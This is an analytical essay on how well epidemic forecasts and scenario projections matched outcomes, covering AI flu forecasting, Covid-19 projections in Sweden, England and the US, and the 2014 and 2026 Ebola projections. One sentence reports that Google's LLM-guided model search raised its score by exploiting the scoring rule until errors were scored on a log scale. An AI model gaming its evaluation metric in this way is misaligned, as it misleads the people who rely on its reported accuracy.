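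Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced almost all of the improvement to the use of corrected data. Hospitals correct their figures for weeks after first reporting them. Teams that forecast in December 2024 had to start from the first figures, but ERA's programs started from the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed.

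| Later change in the latest count | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The system and the ensemble performed equally well where the counts hardly changed. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, produced a fifth of the total difference. Heavily corrected weeks may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, such as many of them falling around Christmas, and a better model might gain more in those weeks. But in these nine cases the ensemble had clearly started from a wrong number. Bracher and Funk still considered it impressive that the system had matched the ensemble, which combines the work of many expert teams.

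Only real-time forecasting can remove such doubts, and Google did it the following winter. Google Research reports that it began submitting weekly influenza forecasts for every state in November 2025, and joined the hubs for Covid-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) soon afterwards. It entered a revised system that combined several machine-written models. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, found that the system consistently matched or outperformed the CDC ensembles for all three diseases, even RSV, for which there was little past data to learn from. Bracher and Funk confirm that it topped all three leaderboards. Shamsi (2026), in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*, announced that it ranked first in CDC's evaluation of the influenza season.

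This is the strongest result so far for AI in epidemic forecasting. The system worked without corrected data and faced the same deadlines as everyone else. It also beat an ensemble that pools all eligible submissions, including Google's own. But the result covers a single winter, and Bracher and Funk caution that relative performance can vary greatly over time. Google Research's *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* bases the ranking on accuracy averaged over the season. Most weeks are not turning points, so a model can have the best average without having predicted the late-December rise.

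The saving in labour may matter more than the gain in accuracy. A hub ensemble needs dozens of expert teams every week, and few countries or diseases have that many. If a machine can write models of similar quality, a health ministry with good records but no modellers could have its own forecasts. Its staff would still have to check that better scores meant better forecasts, because Martinson and colleagues found that the search could improve its score by exploiting the scoring rule. Scoring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this.

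Other machine-learning methods have had mixed results compared with simple methods. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) tested large models trained on many kinds of time series. These models often did best when up to twenty years of influenza records were available. For hospital admissions, which had about three years of data, a small neural network of a much older type did best when admissions were the only input. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) built the SIR equations into a neural network and compared it with entries to Italy's influenza hub. The network's relative WIS was 0.98, barely better than the baseline, while the hub's ensemble scored below 0.6.

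Researchers have also used language models to forecast directly. *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models* introduced PandemicLLM, which treats forecasting as reasoning about text, so it can use policy announcements and reports of new variants alongside numerical data. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added a memory to it in *EpiEvolve*. After each week's results arrive, the system writes a short note on what it got wrong and retrieves the relevant notes for later forecasts.

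Lu and colleagues tested the system on 81 weeks of past US data, from June 2021 to December 2022. For each state, the system classified the coming trend in admissions into one of five categories, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. It was right 62.9% of the time, compared with 56.1% without the memory and 32.5% for the CDC ensemble. After a new variant took over, its accuracy returned to normal in two weeks instead of five.

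The gain from the memory is believable because both versions were scored on the same test. The comparison with CDC is much weaker. The ensemble's members aimed to predict numbers with well-calibrated intervals, and those numbers were converted into trend labels afterwards. During two of the variant periods, the ensemble's labels were right only 13.9% and 16.5% of the time, below the 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the conversion put it at a disadvantage. The test also did not use WIS and was run years after the events. A fair comparison would enter the system in a hub and score its probabilities. Even so, faster recovery after a change of variant is the right goal, since the ensembles are weakest then.

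A more modest use of machine learning is to detect an outbreak's turning points promptly instead of predicting them. *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks using transfer learning* describes a system that combined Google searches with official data and ran live across all 50 states from August 2024. It detected 98% of the outbreaks' onsets and 97% of their peaks. These rates can't be judged without a false-alarm rate, because a system that raised the alarm every week would also catch every onset.

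CDC launched a tool with a similar purpose in October 2026. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports the agency's claim that the tool identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to a week and a half earlier for local areas. The trend estimates behind this claim are nowcasts, not the predictions the headline describes. CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* explains that the agency estimates the effective reproduction number from daily emergency department visits and reports the probability that infections are growing now. The estimate shows only whether infections are rising or falling, so wards can be very full even when it is below 1. But patients reach hospital some time after they are infected, so a manager who learns promptly that infections have begun to fall still gets some notice of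 when admissions will follow.

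## Covid-19 scenario projections compared with what happened

A scenario projection is harder to judge than a forecast of next week's hospital admissions, which can be checked once the hospitals have reported. The projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, and those assumptions may not have held even if the model was sound. Evaluators first have to find out how far reality departed from the assumptions, and then judge the model on the error that remains.

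### Separating a wrong assumption from a wrong model

Suppose a ministry asks in September how many people hospitals will admit each day at the winter peak. The modellers assume that 60% of older people will take a booster vaccine, and their model projects 1,000 admissions a day. In fact, 75% take it. When the modellers rerun the unchanged model with 75%, it projects 800. The difference of 200 is the error from the assumption, and any difference between 800 and the actual peak is error from the model itself.

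| | If the real peak is 600 | If the real peak is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original projection | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rerun with the true booster uptake | 800 | 800 |
| Error from the assumption | 200 too high | 200 too high |
| Error from the model | 200 too high | 200 too low |
| Total error | 400 too high | None |

With a real peak of 1,000, the projection looks perfect only because a wrong guess about boosters hid a fault in the model.

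In March 2021 a team at the University of Warwick projected hospital admissions in England for the months in which the country would leave lockdown. The team's own review, *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022), found that one central projection had matched admissions very well until late July. But the team had assumed that people would return to normal much faster than they did, which pushed the projection up. They had also pushed it down by leaving out the Delta variant, which spread about 67% more easily than the variant before it.

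Rerunning the models with the true conditions takes a lot of work. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, used an easier method for the American projections discussed below. They picked the scenarios closest to what happened, dropped all weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over, and scored the projections for the remaining weeks. They accept that rerunning the models might be a better test.

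Neither method handles behaviour well, because nobody measures it directly. The Warwick model has a single parameter for "precautionary behaviour", which covers distancing, masks, testing and anything else people do to reduce transmission. The team estimates it by fitting the model to cases, admissions and deaths. A rerun that uses this estimate as the "true" behaviour will therefore always come close to the true epidemic, and an error elsewhere in the model can be mistaken for a change in behaviour. It helps to check the estimates against outside data. Keeling and colleagues compared theirs with Google's records of people's movements and found a striking similarity in London, but less in the north-west of England.

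### Sweden, spring 2020

Sweden kept its shops, restaurants and primary schools open in the spring of 2020 and never ordered people to stay at home. *Predictability of COVID-19-related morbidity and mortality based on model estimations* describes how the country's government and health agency left most precautions to the public.

In April 2020 Gardner, Willem and colleagues adapted the agent-based approach of Imperial's Report 9 to Sweden. They used a simulated population based on Swedish statistics, according to the review *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC*. They projected a median of 96,000 deaths by the end of June if Sweden kept its strategy, with an interval of 52,000 to 183,000. They expected demand for intensive care to reach more than 40 times normal capacity.

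Sweden did keep its strategy. About 5,500 people had died by the end of June, roughly a tenth of the interval's lower bound. Intensive care units treated about 550 Covid-19 patients at the peak, slightly more than their normal number of beds.

Part of this error came from the fatality rate, not from behaviour. Sweden has about ten million people, so 96,000 deaths would be almost 1% of the population. Report 9's fatality rate of 0.9% would not have produced that many deaths even if every Swede had caught the virus, so the projection must have used a higher rate, as models do when they add deaths among patients who can't get an intensive care bed. A later study, *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden*, put the rate at about 0.34% in its best-fitting scenario. If that is right, the projection overestimated deaths per infection by a factor of about three and the number of infections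 by a factor of about six.

The sixfold difference is mostly due to behaviour, and whether it counts against the model depends on how one reads the scenario. If the scenario was that Sweden would issue no stay-at-home order, it came true and the model failed badly. But the scenario could also be read as Swedes continuing to meet each other nearly as often as the rules allowed, which never happened. The review describes another Swedish model with the same ambiguity, which projected about 40,000 deaths under distancing alone and 5,000 to 8,000 under stricter isolation. The actual toll fell in the second range, although the government did not impose stricter isolation.

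The later study modelled five scenarios, the first with no measures, and the fourth fitted best. It matched Stockholm's deaths up to the end of May. Choosing the best of five curves afterwards is weak evidence, but the same scenario also fitted later antibody results and a survey that found 2.5% of Stockholm's residents infected around 1 April. A model that matched the deaths only because it overestimated infections and underestimated the fatality rate would have failed those two checks.

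### England's reopening, July 2021

England ended most legal restrictions on 19 July 2021, a move the UK government called Step 4. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 7 July, summarised three university groups' models of the reopening. The results depended above all on how quickly people returned to their pre-pandemic habits. In Warwick's main scenarios, hospital admissions peaked at about 500 to 950 a day if the return took seven months, and at 1,300 to 4,800 a day if it took one month.

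Small differences in vaccine protection mattered nearly as much. If a vaccine prevents 98% of hospital admissions, two of every hundred vaccinated people who would have been admitted without it are still admitted. At 94%, six are, so the number of vaccinated patients triples. The early data on Delta were consistent with both values. SPI-M-O concluded that most scenarios stayed below the January 2021 peak but that it could not rule out a wave of that size.

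People returned to normal slowly. Admissions in England stayed between 500 and 1,000 a day from mid-July until December, close to Warwick's range for the slowest return, so the model was reasonably accurate where its assumption roughly held. But admissions followed a different path from the one projected, and none of the scenarios included the crowds that gathered for the European football championship or the "pingdemic" that followed, when the contact-tracing app sent huge numbers of people alerts to isolate. Keeling and colleagues think the crowds could have been foreseen, but not the size of their effect.

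Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell are much harsher in *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*. Two of them work at a centre for the philosophy of epidemiology shared by Durham University and the University of Johannesburg, and Hellewell had been a modeller at LSHTM. They point to a separate set of SPI-M-O scenarios, in which the reproduction number on 19 July ranged from 1.1 to 2.1. The scenarios projected between 100 and 10,000 daily admissions, and they compare this to planning a party when the number of guests could be anywhere in that range.

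The range was too wide for deciding how many beds to buy. SPI-M-O instead recommended a contingency plan, which was cheaper and could work even if nobody knew where the wave would peak. The plan would start when admissions reached half the level that would overwhelm hospitals, because infections already under way would double admissions whatever the government did.

Streicher and colleagues have a better point about the weeks before the reopening could have had any effect. Until about the end of July, actual admissions were above the top of SPI-M-O's range. Assumptions about 19 July can't explain that, because the patients had caught the virus earlier. Infections during the last football matches may account for some of it, but SPI-M-O had been too confident about the near future while being very vague about August. A later UK government check was more favourable, finding that admissions had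 "tracked around the central scenarios".

On 18 July a member of the modelling group made a prediction with no conditions attached, saying on television that it was "almost inevitable" that cases would reach 100,000 a day. Daily cases had just peaked at about 45,000, and they stayed near 30,000 from August to November.

### Omicron, December 2021

The Omicron variant reached Britain in November 2021, and by mid-December its cases were doubling every two days. On 8 December the government moved to "Plan B", which meant working from home where possible, masks in most indoor public places and proof of vaccination or a negative test at some venues. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* compared keeping Plan B with returning to either of two stages of the spring lockdown. The last row of the table gives weekly averages from *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term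 projections of hospital admissions*.

| Measures in England | Peak admissions a day | Peak deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Pubs and restaurants outdoors only (Step 2) | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Pubs and non-essential shops closed (Step 1) | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |
| What happened, under Plan B only | 2,040 | 253 |

Streicher and colleagues put the peak in deaths even lower, at 202. Both figures are far below the range projected for Plan B and within the range projected for something close to a lockdown.

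One projection of England's first Omicron wave was more than six times too high, even though its assumption about severity was almost exactly right. On 23 December 2021, Keeling and Dyson's model projected a peak of 13,600 admissions a day, assuming that Omicron was 50% as severe as Delta and that measures were comparable to Plan B. Their later study of the wave, *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak* (2024), estimated that an infection with Omicron carried 49% of Delta's risk of hospital admission. Most critics blamed the assumption that Omicron was as dangerous as Delta. LSHTM did assume this, but SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) explains that the published table drew on Warwick scenarios in which Omicron was only 20% to 50% as severe.

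Severity explains more of the error in projected deaths. The bottom of the Plan B range, 600 deaths for 3,000 admissions, implies that 20% of patients would die, and the top implies 60%. Streicher and colleagues note that the share of patients who died had already fallen from 43% in England's first wave to 16% with Delta, and that it was about 10% with Omicron. Changes in the public's behaviour could not explain the gap between 10% and 60%, and a comparison with earlier waves would have exposed the problem. SPI-M-O said that its ranges combined different scenarios and were imprecise, but a reader could hardly guess from this that the top figure was so implausible.

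The error in admissions had several other causes. Omicron probably passed from person to person faster than Delta, so the same doubling time implied a lower R0 and a smaller peak. Booster vaccinations roughly tripled, from about 286,000 a day in November to a high of more than 850,000. Keeling and Dyson think the most important cause was a sudden change in behaviour. Omicron's growth rate exceeded Delta's by about 0.4 a day until 13 December, but by only about 0.2 afterwards. In a simple SIR model with a seven-day infectious period and half the population susceptible, cutting the growth rate from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the peak from 4.4% of the population infected in a day to 1.9%. Their full model, run with the final estimates of Omicron's properties but without the change in behaviour, gives about 27,000 admissions a day.

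That last number depends on the fitted behaviour parameter, so it could reflect other faults in the model. The break on 13 December is more convincing. It shows up in the variant's share of positive tests, which doesn't depend on severity, and it came at the same time in all seven regions of England. Surveys also recorded more testing, more mask-wearing and fewer contacts over Christmas.

It is less clear why people changed their behaviour, and the reason affects what the modellers got wrong. Plan B's advice to work from home took effect on 13 December. If Plan B itself halved Omicron's growth, the modellers underestimated a policy in their scenario, but if the cause was fear and school holidays, they were right about the policy and left out those other influences.

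### When does a scenario become a forecast?

SPI-M-O had described what would happen if restrictions stayed as they were, and the government then left them unchanged. Streicher and colleagues argue that this choice turned the projection into a forecast and that it can be judged as one.

The modellers reply that they never made a prediction. The December table carried the words "These are not forecasts or predictions". Graham Medley, who chaired the group, told The Independent (*‘It’s not an exact science’*) that "we are illustrating possibilities for government". Keeling and colleagues add that a true prediction would have to include every way the public might behave and every variant that might emerge, and would probably be too vague to use.

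The philosophers mistakenly treat Plan B as the scenario's only condition. The models also assumed that people would not become more careful than the rules required, and SPI-M-O warned that changes in behaviour could make a big difference in either direction. When people did become more careful, the scenario no longer described what was happening, even though Plan B was still in force.

But if this defence is right, the projection was much less useful. Ministers could set the rules but not how frightened people would be, so they needed to know what would happen under Plan B if the public reacted as it probably would. The December paper had already credited voluntary caution with holding down admissions since July, and a scenario in which people cut their contacts as Omicron spread would have been easy to add. SPI-M-O also refused to attach probabilities to the outcomes, so ministers had to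 guess which part of a tenfold range to take seriously.

Officials treated the numbers as predictions. SAGE's minutes of 16 December, *S1437 SAGE 99 Minute*, record that without further measures the modelling "indicates a peak of at least 3,000 hospital admissions per day". A government paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists the ranges as what keeping to Plan B "would mean", with the main uncertainties underneath. In January the MP Steve Baker, a prominent critic of restrictions, told PoliticsHome that deaths would never approach even SAGE's most optimistic scenario. The Institute for Government's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* had pointed out in December that the figures were not a worst case, although some defenders assumed they were.

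In the December statement, SPI-M-O also made an actual forecast, that admissions were "highly likely" to reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year. The weekly average was 2,040 on 1 January. The forecast was about right, though it looked only two weeks ahead and many of the patients were already infected when it was made.

### What South Africa did differently

South Africa had its Omicron wave before the United Kingdom did. Streicher and colleagues say that SAGE's modellers should have made more use of data from that wave, and that they relied too heavily on transmission models when simpler methods were available. In December 2021, Streicher had tried one such method, using the peak in recorded deaths in Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. Streicher multiplied that figure by 2.4, mainly because about half of Gauteng's Covid-19 deaths went unrecorded, and scaled the result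 to the United Kingdom's population. The resulting worst case was 350 deaths a day for the United Kingdom, or 295 for England.

The estimate was far better than SPI-M-O's range, but it was a single estimate, and its author brought it up again after it had succeeded. South African data could also mislead. One analysis from there put Omicron's risk of hospital admission at 20% of Delta's, less than half of what Keeling and Dyson later found for England. An early British estimate of 65% to 89% was too high. SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) called it extremely difficult to produce a precise figure so soon. The evidence reasonably suggested that Omicron was milder by an unknown amount, and a simple calculation from Gauteng was worth using alongside the models as a check.

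The South African Covid-19 Modelling Consortium, which advised the government, changed its methods after its first forecasts proved inaccurate. In the second wave it stopped publishing projections and instead built indicators to detect and follow the wave. By the third it was producing both long-term projections from transmission models and short-term forecasts from recent trends, so that it could check each against the other. When Omicron came, South Africa kept its existing restrictions, and Streicher and colleagues credit the consortium with making the correct call.

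Streicher and colleagues give no scores for the consortium's Omicron projections, so their claim that it performed much better than SAGE rests mainly on the decision not to tighten restrictions. England did not tighten its restrictions either. The consortium's practice of comparing old forecasts with outcomes is worth copying, and Streicher and colleagues say that SAGE never tested its models this way.

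### The US Scenario Modeling Hub

The United States has the largest body of evidence. Its Scenario Modeling Hub ran 16 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022 and released 14 of them. Of the other two, one was a practice round and one became obsolete before release when Omicron emerged. In each round, four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths over 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another.

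Howerton and colleagues, most of whom took part in the hub, first checked the scenarios. The designers had tried to choose a low and a high value on either side of the true one, such as vaccine uptake of 70% and 80%. They succeeded for 14 of the 19 uncertainties that could be checked. The team lacked the data to check control measures, so the evidence is again weakest on behaviour.

New variants were the main reason the scenarios diverged from what happened. In half of the released rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not included became dominant before the projections ended, on average 22 weeks in. Publishing the results took about five weeks after the scenarios were finished, so a typical round was useful for about four months after publication.

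For the scenarios and weeks closest to reality, the hub's 95% intervals contained about 80% of outcomes, well short of the target but much better than the roughly 40% for the typical single model. Much of the gain comes from how the hub combines models. If one model projects 100 to 200 admissions and another projects 500 to 600, averaging the ends of their intervals gives 300 to 400, a range that is unlikely under both models. The hub instead averages the probabilities, after removing the most extreme values, so its intervals stay wide where the models disagree.

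The ensemble's weighted interval score was 39% better for admissions and 58% better for deaths than that of a naive model, which is easy to outperform over several months. Forecasts made four weeks ahead did better than the projections, as expected, because they used much newer data. The ensemble's central projection correctly predicted whether the epidemic would go up, stay flat or go down 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. It identified only 24% of the increases, fewer than guessing would have.

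The projections were least accurate for the Delta wave, even though their main assumption, how easily the variant spread, was realistic. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than modeled and that people became less cautious during the quiet early summer. Even so, the projections correctly showed that cases would rise again.

The hub did unusually well with Omicron, in the same winter that SPI-M-O's projections missed. Its scenarios contained the true values for both transmissibility and severity, and its ensemble outperformed even the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions. Howerton and colleagues partly credit early data from South Africa, which supports Streicher's argument. They also think American behaviour was fairly stable over those months, so the hub may have avoided the problem that made the English projections inaccurate.

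*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response*, a 2026 evaluation, covers forecasts rather than scenarios but reports similar causes of error. The forecasts consistently put Omicron's peaks about two weeks too late, partly because the models did not account for the fall in contacts over the school holidays and the loss of vaccine protection. The error mattered because so many workers were ill that food deliveries were breaking down, and officials wanted to know when the disruption would end.

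American officials often used the hub's results to compare two policies. In 2022, its projections with and without wider access to new boosters informed the decision to recommend the boosters for most ages. An error that affects both projections equally, such as too high a transmission rate, may have little effect on the comparison. Howerton and colleagues did not test how accurate these comparisons were, which would require estimating what would have happened that winter under the other decision.

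## Ebola projections in 2014 and 2026 compared with case counts

Evaluators could compare Covid-19 projections with fairly complete hospital records. Ebola records are rarely as complete, because outbreaks mostly occur in places with few laboratories, where many patients die at home without a test. Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is ill or has died of it, and patients are not infectious until they have symptoms. Health workers can therefore end an outbreak without a vaccine if they isolate patients quickly and bury the dead safely. CDC's projections of 2014 and 2026 both depend heavily on the share of patients isolated.

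### The projection of 1.4 million cases

In September 2014 Ebola cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, and treatment centres in Monrovia, the capital, were turning patients away. That month Martin Meltzer and colleagues at CDC published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They calculated that if neither control measures nor people's behaviour changed, Liberia and Sierra Leone would together have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015. This figure was based on reported cases. They believed that most cases were going unreported, so they multiplied the figure by 2.5 and got about 1.4 million.

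The factor of 2.5 came from estimates of how many Ebola patients were in hospital beds on 28 August. Experts put the number at about two and a half times what the model, fitted to reported cases, implied. This was a reasonable check, but every later figure was then multiplied by a ratio from a single day.

Most of the projected 1.4 million cases came from the assumption of steady growth. The model started from about 8,000 uncorrected cases at the end of September, so cases had to double every 18 days for sixteen weeks to reach 550,000. With a doubling time of 24 days, the same calculation gives about 200,000.

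The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended in 2016 with about 28,600 reported cases. Critics often compare that number with the projection of 1.4 million, which exaggerates the error because only the projection is corrected for missed cases. Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases by 20 January 2015, while the uncorrected projection for those countries and that date was 550,000, almost 30 times as many.

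Critics called this a failed forecast that could undermine CDC's credibility in the next emergency. CDC's defenders replied that the projection showed what would happen without further action, and that further action was taken. Tom Frieden, the agency's director, had told the New York Times on the day of publication that he expected the response already under way to prevent the worst case. The same paper included a more hopeful scenario, in which the epidemic would start to decline once about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that made transmission less likely.

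The defenders are right that the no-change condition did not hold, but it is much less certain that the warning was the reason. President Obama announced the American military mission to Liberia on 16 September, a week before CDC published, although officials may have seen the numbers earlier. New cases in Liberia began to fall within weeks, before the first American-built treatment unit opened in November. The New York Times reported in 2015 that nine of the eleven units the US military built never treated an Ebola patient. Burial teams, beds that the Liberian government and charities had already opened, and frightened people who stopped touching the sick and the dead probably did more to reduce cases than the American units.

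The evidence that foreign help curbed the epidemic is stronger in Sierra Leone, where cases kept rising into November and new beds arrived while patients still needed them. Adam Kucharski and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra beds there prevented about 57,000 cases, though this estimate also came from comparing the real epidemic with a simulated one.

The case counts are evidence against the 2014 projection's usefulness as a forecast, though they do not refute it. The projection assumed that people in two countries would not change how they nursed the sick and buried the dead, even as hundreds of thousands fell ill, which nobody could have expected.

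### How CDC modelled the 2026 outbreak

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus disease, a type of Ebola disease that had no approved vaccine or drug. The virus had caused only small outbreaks before, and about a third of the people known to have caught it had died. This outbreak was centred on Ituri, a north-eastern Congolese province where armed groups are active.

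Three weeks later, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) published CDC's projections for the next three months in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. They used a branching process, the usual tool for an early outbreak. Each simulation began with one person who caught the virus from an animal, and it ran until transmission stopped or 5,000 people had died. Simulated patients could infect others only after symptoms began, and could still infect mourners after death.

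CDC's supplement, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, sets R0 at about 2.5 and the share of infected people who die at about 33%. The number of people each simulated patient infected varied widely, so in some simulations a small minority of patients caused most of the transmission. On average, roughly 15 days passed between one infection and the next in a chain of transmission.

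The modellers then had to match the simulations to the real outbreak, but they knew little about it. Congolese reports for 24 May listed 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths. Mooring and colleagues therefore ran the model for three possible totals of 50, 100 and 200 deaths. They kept a simulated outbreak only if it had reached the chosen total by 24 May and its first death had come by 24 April, and they continued until they had 500 for each total. From these simulations, they also estimated that the virus had first infected a person around 19 February if 50 people had died, and around 29 January if 200 had.

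This procedure could not determine R0, because a fast epidemic that began in late February and a slower one that began earlier can both produce 50 deaths by 24 May. Mooring and colleagues report that the accepted simulations had a median R0 of 2.51, nearly identical to the value they had put in. That value was an assumption based mainly on other Ebola outbreaks, and the 2026 data provided no evidence for or against it.

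In the last step, health workers began isolating a fixed share of patients on 24 May, set at 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% in the four scenarios. Patients entered isolation an average of two days after falling ill and infected nobody after that. The table shows the results on 22 August for the simulations fitted to 50 deaths. Its second column is 2.51 multiplied by the share of patients not isolated. This ignores the two-day delay, so the values are a little too low.

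| Share isolated | Approximate Rt | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 1.3 | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 0.8 | 1% | 3% |

About six rounds of infection can occur in ninety days. If each round is twice as large as the one before, the sixth is 64 times the size of the starting one. If each is 1.26 times as large, the sixth is only four times the size of the starting one, and if each is 0.75 times as large, the outbreak is dying out. This is why the projections for 20% and 70% isolation differ so much. With 70% isolated, 94% of simulations stayed below 10,000 cases, and with 95% isolated, all of them did.

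The more reassuring results assume the lowest death toll. Even with 70% of patients isolated, 42% of simulations reached 10,000 cases if 200 people had died by 24 May, compared with 6% if 50 had died. CDC's summary featured the version with 50 deaths, although more than 200 suspected deaths were on record.

Jason Asher, the head of CDC's forecasting centre, said at the press briefing that with 20% isolation the model projected more than 20,000 cases in "two out of three of our scenarios", according to NPR Illinois' *CDC report* (2026). The figure in the paper is 65% of the simulations within one scenario. A listener could easily have concluded that most of the scenarios CDC considered led to more than 20,000 cases, when the result applied to the worst of four levels of isolation.

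### What the confirmed counts show

The table gives confirmed cases and deaths in the Congo. The July figures come from *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026). The 22 August figures come from *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026) by the World Health Organization (WHO), and the later figures come from WHO's bulletins, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

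| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | New cases a day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | – |
| 22 August | 5,514 | 2,642 | 88 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 70 |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 72 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 67 |

CDC's projections ended on 22 August, when the outbreak had 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 confirmed deaths. The case count seems to fit the scenario in which health workers isolated 70% of patients, since nearly all of those simulations stayed below 10,000 cases. The death count does not fit that scenario, because fewer than 2,000 people died in 90% of its simulations.

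The two comparisons disagree because 48% of confirmed patients had died, while the model assumed about 33%. The virus may have been deadlier than before, but officials more likely missed many patients who survived. Data from the first known outbreak support the lower rate. After correcting for missed cases, *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (De Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) put that outbreak's fatality rate at 31% before control measures took effect. If a third of infected people die, 2,642 deaths imply about 8,000 cases. That is a minimum, since officials also missed deaths, and some people infected by 22 August had yet to die.

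### Estimates of the true size

Modellers had been trying since May to estimate how many cases had gone uncounted. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) gives two estimates for 27 May, each made with a different method.

The first estimate worked backwards from deaths. One scenario assumed that Ebola had caused 30% of the 240 suspected or confirmed deaths, or 72. At a fatality rate of 33%, 72 deaths would mean 218 cases. But people died about eleven days after falling ill, on average, so if cases were doubling every ten days, the total would have roughly doubled in that time, to 451.

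The second method was based on three infected people who had crossed from the Congo into Uganda. If travellers are as likely to be infected as everyone else, the share of the population infected can be estimated from the number of infected travellers and the volume of traffic. This gave an estimate of 945 cases, with an interval of 196 to 2,274. However, at least two of the three had reportedly gone to Uganda to see a doctor, and the method overestimates the size of an outbreak when people travel because they are ill.

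McCabe and colleagues tried other growth rates and fatality rates and concluded that between 280 and 2,520 people had fallen ill. The agreement between the methods reassured them, but ranges as wide as about 300 to 2,500 and about 300 to 1,300 can easily agree.

*Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), reviewed the modelling available by mid-June. The most recent estimate came from Epiforecasts, a group that includes LSHTM modellers, which had fitted one model to suspected and confirmed cases and deaths in the Congo and to the cases exported to Uganda. The group estimated that between 2,321 and 8,011 people had been infected by 13 June, which is 3.0 to 10.2 times the official count of 782 confirmed cases.

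In August, Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, was still warning of a large undercount. Its representative Yap Boum said experts thought officials were detecting only 30–40% of cases (Cullinan, 2026, *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*). He said this was partly because Bundibugyo patients tend to have milder symptoms without bleeding, which makes the disease hard to tell from others.

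Applied to the count of 22 August, these estimates lead to very different verdicts on CDC's model.

| Assumed share of cases confirmed | Implied cases by 22 August | CDC's category |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,500 | Under 10,000 |
| 40% | 13,800 | 10,000–19,999 |
| 30% | 18,400 | 10,000–19,999 |
| 10% (the upper June estimate) | About 55,000 | 20,000 or more |

If officials had confirmed fewer than about 28% of cases, the outbreak had passed 20,000 cases. The June ratios are probably too high for August, because the number of Ebola laboratories in the Congo had grown from two to 22. But laboratory capacity was no longer the main obstacle to confirming cases. According to WHO's August report, laboratories could test more than 3,000 samples a day but were receiving about 500. Most of the uncounted patients had presumably never come forward.

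### How many patients were isolated?

A fair test also requires the actual level of isolation, and nobody has a good figure for it. Kabasele, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, compared the response with CDC's targets on 21 August. The target was to isolate more than 90% of confirmed patients within 24 hours, and the current value was "not available". A footnote gives the last reported value, from 12 July, as 15–20%, but the main text uses the same numbers and date for the share of new patients who were already known contacts of earlier ones. If the footnote is right, the outbreak was close to CDC's worst scenario in July.

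The places where patients died provide an indirect check. Kabasele and colleagues report that 59% of confirmed deaths occurred outside Ebola treatment units, and WHO's figure for the last week of the projection was 57%. Boum gave 97% for about the same time. Both WHO and Boum counted deaths in ordinary clinics as community deaths, so the definition does not explain the gap. On the lower figures, about four in ten of the confirmed patients who died had reached a treatment unit, and some of them must have arrived too late to prevent much transmission.

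The share isolated also depends on the share detected, because health workers cannot isolate a patient they do not know about. If officials detected 30–40% of cases, at most 40% of patients were in isolation. If patients who survived were as likely to reach a unit as those who died, the figure was about 15%. Survivors probably reached one more often than those who died, so the share isolated may have been between 15% and 40%.

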